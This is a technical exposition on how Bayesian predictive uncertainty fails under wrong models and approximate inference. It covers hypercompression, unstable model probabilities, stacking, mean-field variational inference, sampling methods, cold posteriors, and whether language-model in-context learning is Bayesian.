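Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, meaning that the posterior puts its probability on distributions that are much further from the truth than their average is. The name comes from data compression, where a higher log-probability means a shorter code. A theorem that goes back to Barron guarantees that, over time, the Bayesian prediction has nearly as good a log score as the best distribution on the list, even if all the models are wrong. But the theorem also allows the prediction to score better than the best distribution, and in that case the posterior can be far from that distribution.

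For a single distribution with fixed noise, a better log score goes with a lower squared error. The mixture's variance changes with x, so it can have a better log score and a higher squared error. The mixture may suit a user who needs only the log-probability of the next outcome, but it does not suit one who wants the average outcome at x = 0.5.

### Benign and bad misspecification

Whether hypercompression is possible depends on the shape of the set of models. A set of distributions is convex if every mixture of its members is also a member. A set of regression models with normal noise is not convex. For instance, an equal mixture of two narrow normal distributions centred on −1 and 1 has two peaks, so it isn't normal.

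Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad if some mixture of the models is closer to the truth in KL divergence than any single model, and benign otherwise. If the set of models is convex, misspecification is always benign.

The operator of the faulty gauge from the earlier sections assumes a noise variance of 1. If the real variance is 4, a mixture of his distributions for different lengths can have a variance of 4 and match the truth exactly, so the misspecification is bad. If the real variance is 0.25, mixing only adds spread to distributions that are already too wide, so the misspecification is benign.

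Bad misspecification can lead to hypercompression, but doesn't always. With only one unknown, the operator's posterior still concentrates on the rod's real length, and it soon becomes too narrow to give the mixture extra spread. With 50 unknown coefficients and 100 observations, the posterior stays wide for much longer.

In one run of Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment, the Bayesian predictions had beaten the best single distribution by more than 30 units of total log-probability after about 90 data points. This would be almost impossible if the model and prior were right. When the data come from a known distribution, the ratio of the mixture's density to the true density averages 1, so the chance that it reaches e^K is at most e^(−K). For K = 30, that is less than one in ten trillion. Users can't run this check on real data because they don't know which distribution is best.

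### How far the evidence goes

Grünwald and van Ommen describe their evidence as experimental. A simulation cannot prove that the posterior never converges, because that would require an infinite list of models and unlimited data. Standard Bayes eventually recovers with 50 inputs but needs more data with 100, which suggests that it would never recover with infinitely many. They also show that their example violates the conditions of one of the weakest known theorems that guarantee convergence for wrong models. Grünwald and Langford had already proved a failure of this kind, but for a more artificial classification problem.

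The example is deliberately extreme, since real data rarely include dozens of points with no noise. The problem persists on a smaller scale if the easy points have a little noise. It also doesn't depend on polynomials. *Bayesian Inconsistency under Model Misspecification*, by de Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen, shows the same overfitting with sine and cosine waves. De Heide also found it in real records of daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London, where the noise also appears to vary.

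Changing the prior on the coefficients mostly didn't help. One recommended prior worked well when half the points were easy but failed when the share of easy points was somewhat higher. Several non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data, so the fault is not specific to Bayes' rule. An analyst who plots the data and sees that the noise varies can remove the cause by letting the noise variance depend on x. Grünwald and van Ommen propose a more general fix, SafeBayes, which gives the data less weight relative to the prior. A later section describes it.

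### Model probabilities close to 0 and 1

Model averaging can also fail when the models have no parameters to average over. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, consider a fair coin and two wrong models, one with a 40% chance of heads and one with a 60% chance. The models are equally wrong, so one might hope that each would keep a probability of about one half. The posterior odds in favour of the 60% model are

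$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{\text{heads} - \text{tails}}$$

A lead of 12 heads gives odds of about 130 to 1 between the two models. In 1,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 32, and this difference grows with the square root of the number of tosses. The chance that both models still have a probability above 1% is therefore 27% after 1,000 tosses, 9% after 10,000 and less than 1% after a million.

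Weighting models by their posterior probabilities can make the averaged prediction worse. Suppose a coin is fair, but one model gives heads a 60% chance and the other gives it 40%, and both start with equal prior probability. After 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, the 60% model has a posterior probability of 99.2%, so the average gives a 59.8% chance of heads. Equal weights would have given the correct 50%.

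If one model is slightly better, the posterior will favor it given enough data, but before then the posterior can strongly favor the worse model. When Yang and Zhu change the 40% model to 42%, the worse model still gets a probability above 99% in 14.8% of data sets with 1,000 tosses. The rate of such errors stays above 1% until there are more than 11,000 tosses.

The probabilities of equally wrong models don't always go to 0 or 1. Suppose one model assumes that a balance reads too low and the other that it reads too high, but the balance has no bias. Both models allow biases arbitrarily close to zero, so their predictions converge as the amount of data grows. Their probabilities then vary from one data set to another without going to 0 or 1. Yang and Zhu show that the probabilities of equally wrong models go to these extremes only if the models make different predictions at their best parameter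 values.

They are mainly interested in evolutionary trees, which biologists infer from DNA by treating each possible tree as a model. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind used only 739 DNA positions and gave one tree for five species of great apes a probability of 0.9999. Probabilities of 100% have since become so common that biologists often report only the lower ones, even though different analyses can give conflicting trees.

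Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species that had all split from one another at the same moment. They analyzed it using only the three trees in which the species split in pairs, under the false assumption that every position in the DNA evolves at the same rate. In theory, one tree should get nearly all the probability in large data sets, and each of the three should be that tree a third of the time. The simulations matched this prediction.

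In another simulation, one of the three trees was correct but its middle branch was very short. With 1,000 positions, the correct tree had a probability below 1% in 8.3% of data sets. With 10,000 positions, that share rose to 25.0%, and a wrong tree had a probability above 99% in 16.6% of data sets.

A committed Bayesian can blame the user for leaving the truth off the list of models. Adding the simultaneous split to the list solves the simulated problem, but biologists may find such a split implausible, and the results remain very sensitive to the prior. Yang and Zhu also argue that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in any method of inference. That seems right for prediction, where the user usually knows that the list is incomplete and still needs an accurate variance.

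### What makes a model probability unstable

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, calculated how much its logarithm would vary if we could collect the data again. For two linear regressions that assume a noise variance of σ² when the true one is σ∗²,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log B_{12}) = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\|\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2\|^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^2 \|H_1 - H_2\|^2$$

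Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ are the two models' best approximations to the true average outcomes. H₁ and H₂ are the matrices that turn the observed outcomes into each model's fitted values, and the squared size of their difference measures the flexibility that the models don't share. The Bayes factor is therefore unstable when the models' best approximations are very different, when each model is flexible in ways the other is not, and when the models understate the noise.

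For example, suppose an outcome depends on two unrelated inputs, each with variance 1 and a slope of 0.5, plus noise of variance 1. Each model includes only one of the inputs. The models are equally wrong, so the log Bayes factor is zero on average. With 100 observations and weak priors, the first term is about 50 and the second is about 1, which gives a standard deviation of 7.1. One model gets a probability of at least 99% when the log Bayes factor is at least 4.6 in either direction, which happens in about half of data sets with 100 observations and 84% of those with 1,000.

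Oelrich and colleagues checked two published analyses by resampling the data, which imitates collecting them again. The first analysis compares nine versions of a model of the whole economy that central banks use. On the original data, one version had a probability of 0.99. In 1,000 resampled data sets, some version reached 0.99 in only 35%, and five different versions did so. The economists who built the model seem not to have trusted the result either, because they kept using the basic version, which had a probability of 0.01.

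The second analysis used brain scans of 25 people to find where sound enters a network of three brain regions. The published probability for one region was 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the people, most samples strongly favoured that region, but some gave conclusive support to another, and few fell in between. Resampling only approximates new data, so the exact share of samples favouring each region is uncertain. But a slightly different selection of the same 25 people should not reverse a probability of 1.00.

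The predictive variance from model averaging is unstable in the same way. Once one model has nearly all the probability, disagreement between models adds almost nothing to the variance, even though another sample might have given nearly all of it to a different model.

### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combined prediction does on held-out data. Yao and colleagues extended it from single-number predictions to whole predictive distributions. For each observation, they take each model's predictive density for that outcome after fitting the model to all the others. They then choose the weights that maximise

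$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \log \sum_k w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

where y₋ᵢ means all the outcomes except the i-th. Fitting every model n times would take too long, so they fit each one once and reweight its posterior draws to approximate the effect of removing an observation.

The logarithm is outside the sum over models, so stacking scores the combined prediction, and a model can receive weight because it compensates for the others' errors. For the coin with 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, stacking gives the 60% model a weight of 53%, and the combined prediction is a 50.6% chance of heads.

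Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models have the same variance but means of 1, 2, ..., 8. Model averaging eventually puts all its weight on the model with mean 3, which has a KL divergence of 0.08 from the truth. With unlimited data, stacking would give about 62% of the weight to that model and 38% to the one with mean 4, which reduces the divergence to about 0.01.

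Stacking is also less sensitive to arbitrary choices. If we add a second copy of the model with mean 4, model averaging doubles that model's share of the prior, while the stacked prediction stays the same. The width of a vague prior is another arbitrary choice. If a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, widening its prior standard deviation from 10 to 1,000 hardly changes the model's predictions, but it divides the marginal likelihood by about 100. Stacking weights would hardly change, because they depend only on the predictions.

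In simulated regressions with 15 inputs, Yao and colleagues first gave each model a single input, so every model was wrong. Stacking had the best log score at nearly all sample sizes. They then used nested models, the largest of which was correct. Bayesian model averaging should do well here, but with up to 200 observations it did worse than stacking, which they attribute to unsuitable priors on the coefficients. If the priors are correct and the candidates include the true model, Bayesian model averaging gives the best possible predictions on average, so stacking can at most match it.

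Stacking does worse when data are scarce. Its weights become unstable, and Yao and colleagues found that the approximate held-out scores were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. Stacking also can't reproduce the true distribution when no mixture of the candidates resembles it. Yoo (2018) also notes, in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, that some true distributions are not mixtures at all. In the example with mean 3.4, the stacked distribution has a variance of 1.24 instead of 1 because mixing two means adds spread. A single model with an unknown mean would solve this problem, and Yao and colleagues recommend building such a larger model where possible.

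Stacking might not have prevented the failure with the points at the origin. Each polynomial model would still average over its coefficients to make held-out predictions, and the small variance of those predictions at x = 0 would give the model a high log score. Grünwald and van Ommen did not test stacking, but when they used held-out log scores to choose how much weight to give the data, the results were terrible. Choosing the weight by held-out squared error worked well for predicting the average outcome, but squared error can't be used to judge whether the stated variances are right.

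Held-out scores, like other checks on past outcomes, are weak evidence of how well a model predicts at inputs far from the data. Near x = 1, the line y = x and the curve y = x² give nearly the same predictions, but at x = 10 they predict 10 and 100.

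## Errors from approximating the posterior

The failures described so far would occur even if a computer calculated every posterior exactly, which is impossible for large models such as neural networks. The denominator of Bayes' rule is an integral over all parameter values, and a network with 1,000 weights has 10^1000 possible settings even if each weight can take only ten values. Neural networks have no formula for the posterior, unlike linear regression and Gaussian processes, where normal priors and normal noise give a normal posterior that can be calculated directly.

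Practitioners therefore replace the posterior with an approximation, and the variance they report is the exact posterior's variance plus an approximation error. The user sees only the total. If this total is too small, the model may be wrong or the approximation may be poor, and these problems need different fixes.

### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference approximates the exact posterior p with a distribution q, chosen from a family of simple distributions to minimize the KL divergence KL(q‖p). In the mean-field version, the parameters are independent under q, and each usually has a normal distribution.

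Suppose the exact posterior for two parameters is normal, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Let Λ be the inverse of its covariance matrix. If q has the right mean and variances s₁ and s₂, the divergence is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac12\left(\Lambda_{11}s_1 + \Lambda_{22}s_2 - \log s_1 - \log s_2\right)$$

This is smallest when each sᵢ equals 1/Λᵢᵢ, which here is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. That is the variance one parameter would have if we knew the other exactly.

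Since q has the same variance for both parameters and no correlation, its variance is 0.19 in every direction. The table shows the sum and the difference divided by √2, which puts them on the same scale as the single parameter.

| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Exact probability inside the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 1 | 0.19 | 61% |
| Sum of the two | 1.9 | 0.19 | 46% |
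| Difference of the two | 0.1 | 0.19 | 99% |

Mean-field inference understates the variance of the sum tenfold but overstates the variance of the difference, so the usual rule that it understates uncertainty does not hold for every combination of parameters. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, analyse two versions of that rule, one for the variances of single parameters and one for the entropy of the whole distribution. In the table, the rule holds for single parameters, but a prediction usually depends on a combination of parameters, so its variance may be overstated.

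Choosing different independent distributions would not remove the problem. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2025) prove that if the exact posterior has dependent parameters, a factorised approximation can match at most one of three things: the variances, the diagonal entries of Λ, or the generalised variance, which for a normal distribution is the determinant of the covariance matrix. In the example, matching these requires variances of 1, 0.19 and 0.44 respectively. Plummer (2026) likewise finds in *Functional Bias and Tangent-Space Geometry in Variational Inference* that the error depends on which summary of the posterior we want.

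### Too much variance where the data are

In a linear regression with two input variables, the prediction at (x₁, x₂) is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, so each prediction depends on one combination of the parameters. The posterior in the example could arise if both parameters had a prior variance of 1.9 and every observed input had x₂ = −x₁. The data would then constrain the difference between the parameters but not their sum. At inputs like the observed ones, mean-field inference gives an epistemic variance of 0.19 instead of 0.1, but it understates the variance at inputs unlike any in the data.

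Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that, for linear regression in which all the weights have independent priors with the same variance, the mean-field epistemic variance averaged over the training inputs is never smaller than the exact one.

A short calculation explains why. Let X be the matrix of training inputs, σ² the noise variance and 1/α the prior variance of each weight, so that Λ = XᵀX/σ² + αI. Let Σ be the exact posterior covariance and S the mean-field one. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. Both tr(ΛS) and tr(ΛΣ) equal the number of weights, so

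$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\mathrm{tr}(X^\top X S) + \alpha\,\mathrm{tr}(S) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\mathrm{tr}(X^\top X \Sigma) + \alpha\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$$

The mean-field variance of each weight is never larger than the exact one, so tr(S) is at most tr(Σ), and the first term on the left must be at least as large as the first term on the right. Those terms are proportional to the epistemic variance averaged over the training inputs, so this average is at least as large under the mean-field approximation as under the exact posterior.

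The overstatement can be extreme in high dimensions. Suppose every weight has a prior variance of 1, all the training inputs lie along one diagonal direction, and the data reduce the exact posterior variance in that direction to 0.01. Mean-field inference gives a variance of 0.02 in that direction with two weights, 0.50 with 100 weights, and 0.91 with 1,024 weights, which is close to the prior variance. This happens because each weight's mean-field variance depends on an average over all directions, and the data affect only one of them.

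Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted a curve with a sum of bumps. Increasing the number of bumps from 16 to 1,024 barely changed the exact predictions, but the mean-field intervals went from about right to far too wide. They also trained two neural networks on a sine wave, and the wider network had much wider intervals around the data. This evidence is preliminary, and they describe the extension to deep learning as a conjecture in their conference slides.

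Other work suggests that wide mean-field networks learn too little from the data. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* for very wide networks whose hidden units compute an odd function, meaning h(−z) = −h(z). *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* points to another cause. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves a network's function unchanged, so the posterior has many equivalent peaks, which a single factorised normal distribution can't represent well.

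### Effects on tuning, and a repair

The excess variance also distorts the hyperparameters. Users of variational inference can't compute the marginal likelihood, so they tune by maximising a lower bound on it, known as the ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO} = \log p(y) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

For linear regression, the noise variance that maximises this bound is the average squared residual plus the average epistemic variance at the training inputs. Mean-field inference overstates the second term, so it also overstates the noise. *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO* (Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes, 2026) gives a second proof of the result on training inputs and shows that each round of tuning pushes the estimated signal-to-noise ratio below the value that exact inference would give. The model then fits the training data too loosely. One round of tuning worsens the fit even when the user starts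 from the best hyperparameters.

Harvey and colleagues find the same bias when q has a diagonal covariance matrix plus a few shared directions of variation. If q has only the shared directions, with almost no variance elsewhere, the bias reverses and the model overfits. So mean-field inference affects the predicted values as well as their variances, although its mean in this model is exactly right when the hyperparameters are fixed.

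Fan and colleagues propose variational bagging to recover the missing correlations. They resample the data with replacement many times, fit a mean-field approximation to each resample, and average the results. The centre of the approximation shifts between resamples in a way that reflects the correlations between parameters. If the model is correct, their large-sample formula gives variances of 1.19 and a covariance of 0.9 for the two-parameter example. The covariance is exact, but the variances are too large by the mean-field variance of 0.19.

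They suggest correcting this by halving the variances, reasoning that the exact and mean-field variances agree when the model is correct. The two variances differ here, and halving gives 0.595, which is impossible with a covariance of 0.9 because the correlation would be above 1. Subtracting the mean-field variance instead would give the right answer.

### When the wrong model matters more

For a model with a fixed number of parameters, the approximation error in predictions disappears as data accumulate, but the error from a wrong model remains. Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove that the total variation distance between the variational and exact predictive distributions becomes negligible relative to the distance between the exact predictive distribution and the truth. This happens because the variational and exact posteriors concentrate on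 the same pseudo-true parameter.

Suppose the exact epistemic variance at some input is 1.9/n after n rounds of data collection, and mean-field inference gives 0.19/n. The assumed noise variance is 1, but the true one is 4. After one round, the exact and mean-field predictive variances are 2.9 and 1.19. After 100 rounds they are 1.02 and 1.00, while the expected squared error is about 4, so a better approximation would barely improve the predictive variance.

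In one simulation, Wang and Blei generated documents from 15 topics and fitted a model that allowed only 10. With at least 200 documents, mean-field inference predicted about as well as a much slower method that samples from the exact posterior. For prediction, they advise improving the model before the approximation.

That advice needs two qualifications. The theorem assumes that the data grow while the number of parameters stays fixed, which poorly describes a network with more weights than observations. The epistemic part is also wrong by a factor of ten at every n in the example. This hardly affects the total, but it matters to someone who uses the epistemic part to decide where to collect more data.

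### Laplace approximation, dropout and ensembles

The Laplace approximation centers a normal distribution on the most probable weights, which ordinary training can find. The distribution's log-density has the same curvature at that point as the log-posterior. Unlike mean-field inference, the Laplace approximation can represent correlations between weights. But it describes only one peak of the posterior, and inverting the full curvature matrix takes computation proportional to the cube of the number of weights.

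Sampling weights from this normal distribution can produce very poor predictions. For example, if a tiny network computes w₁w₂x and the data show that w₁w₂ is close to 1, the plausible weights lie along a curve. A normal approximation centered at (1, 1) replaces that curve with the straight line w₁ + w₂ = 2. The weights (3, −1) are on this line, but they make the network predict −3x instead of roughly x.

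A common remedy is to replace the network with its linear approximation around the best weights θ̂. If g(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights and Σ is the Laplace covariance, the predictive variance becomes

$$\sigma^2 + g(x)^\top \Sigma\, g(x)$$

In the tiny network, the linear approximation to the product is w₁ + w₂ − 1, which is still 1 at (3, −1). The second approximation therefore cancels an error from the first.

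In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) tested this linearised version on standard regression data sets. They sorted each data set by one input and held out the middle third, so the networks had to predict inside a gap. On two of the data sets, mean-field inference and a single trained network both failed catastrophically. The linearised Laplace approximation was the only method that did well on ordinary test sets and also avoided such failures in the gaps. The networks had only 50 hidden units per layer, so the full matrix was small enough to handle.

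Monte Carlo dropout takes less effort. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed keeping dropout on at prediction time, running the network many times, and using the spread of its outputs as the epistemic variance. They interpreted the procedure as a form of variational inference.

In Monte Carlo dropout, the spread of the predictions depends on the dropout rate, which the user often fixes in advance. Suppose an output is the sum of ten units, each of which contributes 0.2 when it is on and is independently off half the time. Each unit's contribution has a variance of 0.01, so the output has a variance of 0.1. If a million more observations leave the weights unchanged, the variance is still 0.1, whereas a real epistemic variance would shrink.

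A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of their predictions, and its epistemic variance is the variance among them. The networks can end up at several peaks of the posterior, which a single normal distribution can't represent. But the spread of their predictions depends on the training procedure and isn't guaranteed to match the posterior. For the straight line through the origin fitted earlier, only one slope minimizes the training loss, so every member ends up with the same line. The ensemble's epistemic variance is therefore zero everywhere, while the exact value is x²/6.

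### Small variance between clusters of data

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. They prove that if the variance is small at two clusters of data, neither mean-field inference nor dropout can give a large variance between them. For dropout applied only to the hidden units, the variance at any point between two inputs is at most the larger of the variances at those inputs. For mean-field inference, if the two inputs are on opposite sides of the origin and equally far from it, the variance between them is at most the sum of their variances, so if the variance is 0.01 at each input, it can't exceed 0.02 between them.

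The reason is easiest to see with one input and fixed first-layer weights. If the output weights vⱼ are independent, the variance of the function is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(v_j)\,h(a_jx + b_j)^2$$

Each term in the variance is zero on one side of a point and rises as a parabola on the other. A sum of such curves can dip between two inputs but can't bulge upwards. Under the exact posterior, the output weights are correlated, which adds negative terms that cancel the variance at the clusters but not between them. When Foong and colleagues sampled from the exact posterior, the variance rose in the gap.

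Networks with two or more hidden layers can in principle represent any continuous pattern of variances, even with independent weights. In practice, training did not find the right pattern, and in deeper networks the standard deviation between clusters was often about ten times too small. When Foong and colleagues started from weights that already gave a good pattern, further training destroyed it, so the variational objective must be at least part of the cause.

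The fault can make choosing data by predictive variance worse than choosing it at random. Foong and colleagues used a data set of 11,934 records from a ship's engine. They started with five labelled cases, repeatedly added the case with the largest predictive variance, and compared this with adding cases at random. They used a Gaussian process, the limit of a very wide network, as a stand-in for exact inference. The table gives the root mean squared error after 50 additions, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1.

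| Method | Chosen by variance | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, one hidden layer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Dropout, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Mean-field, four hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, four hidden layers | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, the mean-field network kept choosing cases at the edges of the data and ignored whole clusters near the centre.

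### Sampling with long chains

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw a sequence of weight settings, each made by randomly changing the one before, so that in the long run the settings follow the exact posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) proposes each change by simulating a particle that slides over a surface defined by the posterior density. Each step of the simulation needs the gradient over the whole data set, which makes HMC extremely slow for neural networks.

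Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on 512 specialised processors. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, each sample took about 70,000 steps. The full run needed as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. They wanted a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and did not intend HMC for everyday use.

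There was no proof that the chains had converged. One check compares the spread of predictions within each chain with the spread when all the chains are pooled. The two nearly matched for 91% of predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a set of film reviews. Some individual weights clearly had not converged, but different weights can give the same predictions.

The next table compares HMC on CIFAR-10 with the methods that need less compute. The last column is the average total variation between a method's predicted probabilities and HMC's. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two.

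| Method | Accuracy | Same top category as HMC | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Best cheaper sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

A deep ensemble was closer to the exact posterior here than mean-field inference was, even though many people regard ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian inference. But methods closer to the posterior were not necessarily better calibrated. The ensemble and mean-field inference had the best calibration, while HMC's confidence was lower than its accuracy. The next section explains why HMC also did worse than the ensemble on corrupted photographs.

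Sampling now takes less computation than it did. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025), Sommer, Robnik and colleagues start each chain from a network already fitted by ordinary training, then use a sampler that keeps the particle's energy constant. They report that it runs up to ten times as fast as a standard version of HMC, with predictions at least as good. Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2025) use only a small batch of data at each step, in an order chosen to reduce the resulting error. For image classifiers, their samples were better calibrated than networks trained in the ordinary way. However, the sampling explored only the regions around individual peaks, so the results do not show how the whole posterior would behave.

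### The cold posterior effect

In *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks predicted better when they sharpened the posterior artificially. They raised it to a power 1/T, where T is the temperature:

$$p_T(\theta \mid y) \propto \big[p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}$$

Raising the posterior density to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, gives a "cold" posterior when T is below 1. For a normal posterior, this multiplies the covariance matrix by T. In one set of experiments, the ordinary posterior, with T = 1, did worse than a single trained network. If the model and prior were right and the computation exact, no other temperature could do better on average, so at least one of these three assumptions must have been wrong.

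Izmailov and colleagues attribute the effect to data augmentation, the practice of adding shifted or mirrored copies of each photograph to the training data. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. On the film reviews, HMC had its best accuracy and log score at T = 1.

Laurence Aitchison has suggested that the likelihood is wrong because the creators of image data sets remove ambiguous pictures. Suppose they keep a picture only if five people independently give it the same label. If each person gives that label with probability p, all five give it with probability p⁵. A model that uses p instead gives the data too little weight, and a colder posterior partly makes up for this. Other researchers, including Fortuin and colleagues, blame unsuitable priors on the weights.

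Odgers and colleagues add an explanation that requires neither a wrong model nor augmented data. Mean-field inference overstates the variance near the training data, and a low temperature reduces that variance. In the two-parameter example, a temperature of 0.53 lowers the mean-field variance of the difference from 0.19 to the correct 0.1, but correcting the variance of the sum would take a temperature of 10. On real data sets, they found that temperatures below 1 brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones for test cases like the training data. Test cases unlike the training data needed higher temperatures, often above 1.

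These explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for some cases. But Wenzel and colleagues used a sampler, so the mean-field argument can't explain their original result. A temperature chosen on familiar test cases may also shrink the variance on unfamiliar inputs, where it is already too small.

### Networks trained to output predictions

Instead of approximating a posterior over weights, a network can learn to output the posterior predictive distribution directly. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), Müller and colleagues call this a prior-data fitted network. They draw many artificial data sets from a prior, hide one outcome in each, and train a network to predict it from the rest. If D is the visible data, x the input of the hidden outcome and q the network's prediction, the average loss is

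$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(\tilde y \mid x, D)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The loss is therefore smallest when the network outputs the exact posterior predictive distribution. In the example of the rod measured with an accurate gauge, we would simulate many rods, each with two readings, and train the network to predict the second reading from the first. For a first reading of 102 mm, a perfectly trained network would output a normal distribution with mean 101 and variance 1.5, without applying Bayes' rule.

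The best-known example is TabPFN, by Hollmann and colleagues, which makes predictions for small tables of data. It is trained once, on artificial tables, and can then make predictions for a new table within seconds because most of the computation for inference was done during training.

The approximation error is small only on average over data sets drawn from the prior. A first reading of 140 mm would almost never occur in the simulations, so the training does not determine what the network outputs for it. More data in the user's table may not help. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) argues that the bias disappears only if the predictions come to depend mainly on cases close to the test input, which the usual network design does not ensure.

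These networks also output the whole predictive distribution without separating out epistemic uncertainty. Nagler and Rügamer (2025) recover uncertainty about quantities such as the predicted mean by repeatedly simulating further data from the network. A later section describes this technique, called a martingale posterior.

### Testing whether a language model's predictions are Bayesian

A large language model can also make predictions from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Some researchers have proposed that this in-context learning is approximately Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian? A Martingale Perspective*.

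Their test uses a property that every Bayesian model has when the order of the observations doesn't matter. The current prediction must equal the average of the predictions the model expects to make after one more observation. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in four tosses, and the prior on its probability of heads is flat. The predicted probability of heads is 2/3. It will rise to 5/7 after another head and fall to 4/7 after a tail, and the average is

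$$\frac23\cdot\frac57 + \frac13\cdot\frac47 = \frac23$$

A sequence of predictions with this property is a martingale. Falck and colleagues gave language models sequences such as coin tosses, had the models continue them, and checked whether the predictions drifted. They found that the predictions violated the martingale property, and that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more examples as a Bayesian model's would. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

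A model can pass the test and still give an untrustworthy variance. For example, a model that always gives heads a 50% chance passes, because its predictions match those from a prior that puts all its probability on the coin being fair. If a model fails, no single prior and likelihood for exchangeable data can produce its predictions, so there is no posterior to define the split into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

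A later paper, *LLMs Are Bayesian, in Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), attributes the violations to how language models encode each word's position. It argues that predictions come close to the Bayesian ones when averaged over different orderings of the examples. If so, this partly defends the Bayesian account, but a user normally supplies the examples in only one order. Reordering the same tosses can change the model's prediction, whereas a Bayesian who considers the order irrelevant would make the same prediction each time.

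## Neural networks and inputs unlike the training data

Even an exact posterior may not tell people when to stop relying on a neural network. Suppose a hospital trains a network on X-rays from one scanner and then buys a different scanner. The staff would like the epistemic part of the predictive variance to rise on images unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. Many papers assume that a Bayesian network will provide this warning, because functions that agree on the training data can differ elsewhere.

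### Why Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee a warning

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, argue that this doesn't follow. With the inputs written out, the posterior over the weights is

$$p(\theta \mid x, y) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

Each factor in the product is the probability of an outcome given its input and does not depend on how common that input is. The variance rises away from the data only if the prior contains many functions that agree at the observed inputs and differ elsewhere.

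Their thought experiment has only two functions, which differ at every input. Say they are g(x) = x and h(x) = x + 1, with equal prior probability and a noise variance of 1. If g generates 20 observations between 0 and 1, the posterior odds in its favour are typically about 22,000 to 1. The epistemic variance is then the same at x = 0.5 and x = 1,000, about 0.00005.

The low variance at 1,000 is justified here because g is also correct there, but the user cannot tell from it that the input is unusual. Whether an input is unusual is a separate question from whether its outcome is uncertain. Some unusual inputs, such as a photograph of a shirt shown to a network that recognises digits, have no correct outcome.

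For some priors the two questions do have nearly the same answer. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, rewrite the earlier formula for a Gaussian process's epistemic variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = k(x,x) - \sum_{i=1}^n \beta_i(x)\,k(x,x_i)$$

With a squared exponential kernel, the first term is constant. The sum consists of bumps centred on the training inputs, and a sum of this kind is also a common way to estimate the density of a set of points. The variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs. The approximation is loose because the coefficients βᵢ change with x, and it probably becomes much worse when there are many input variables.

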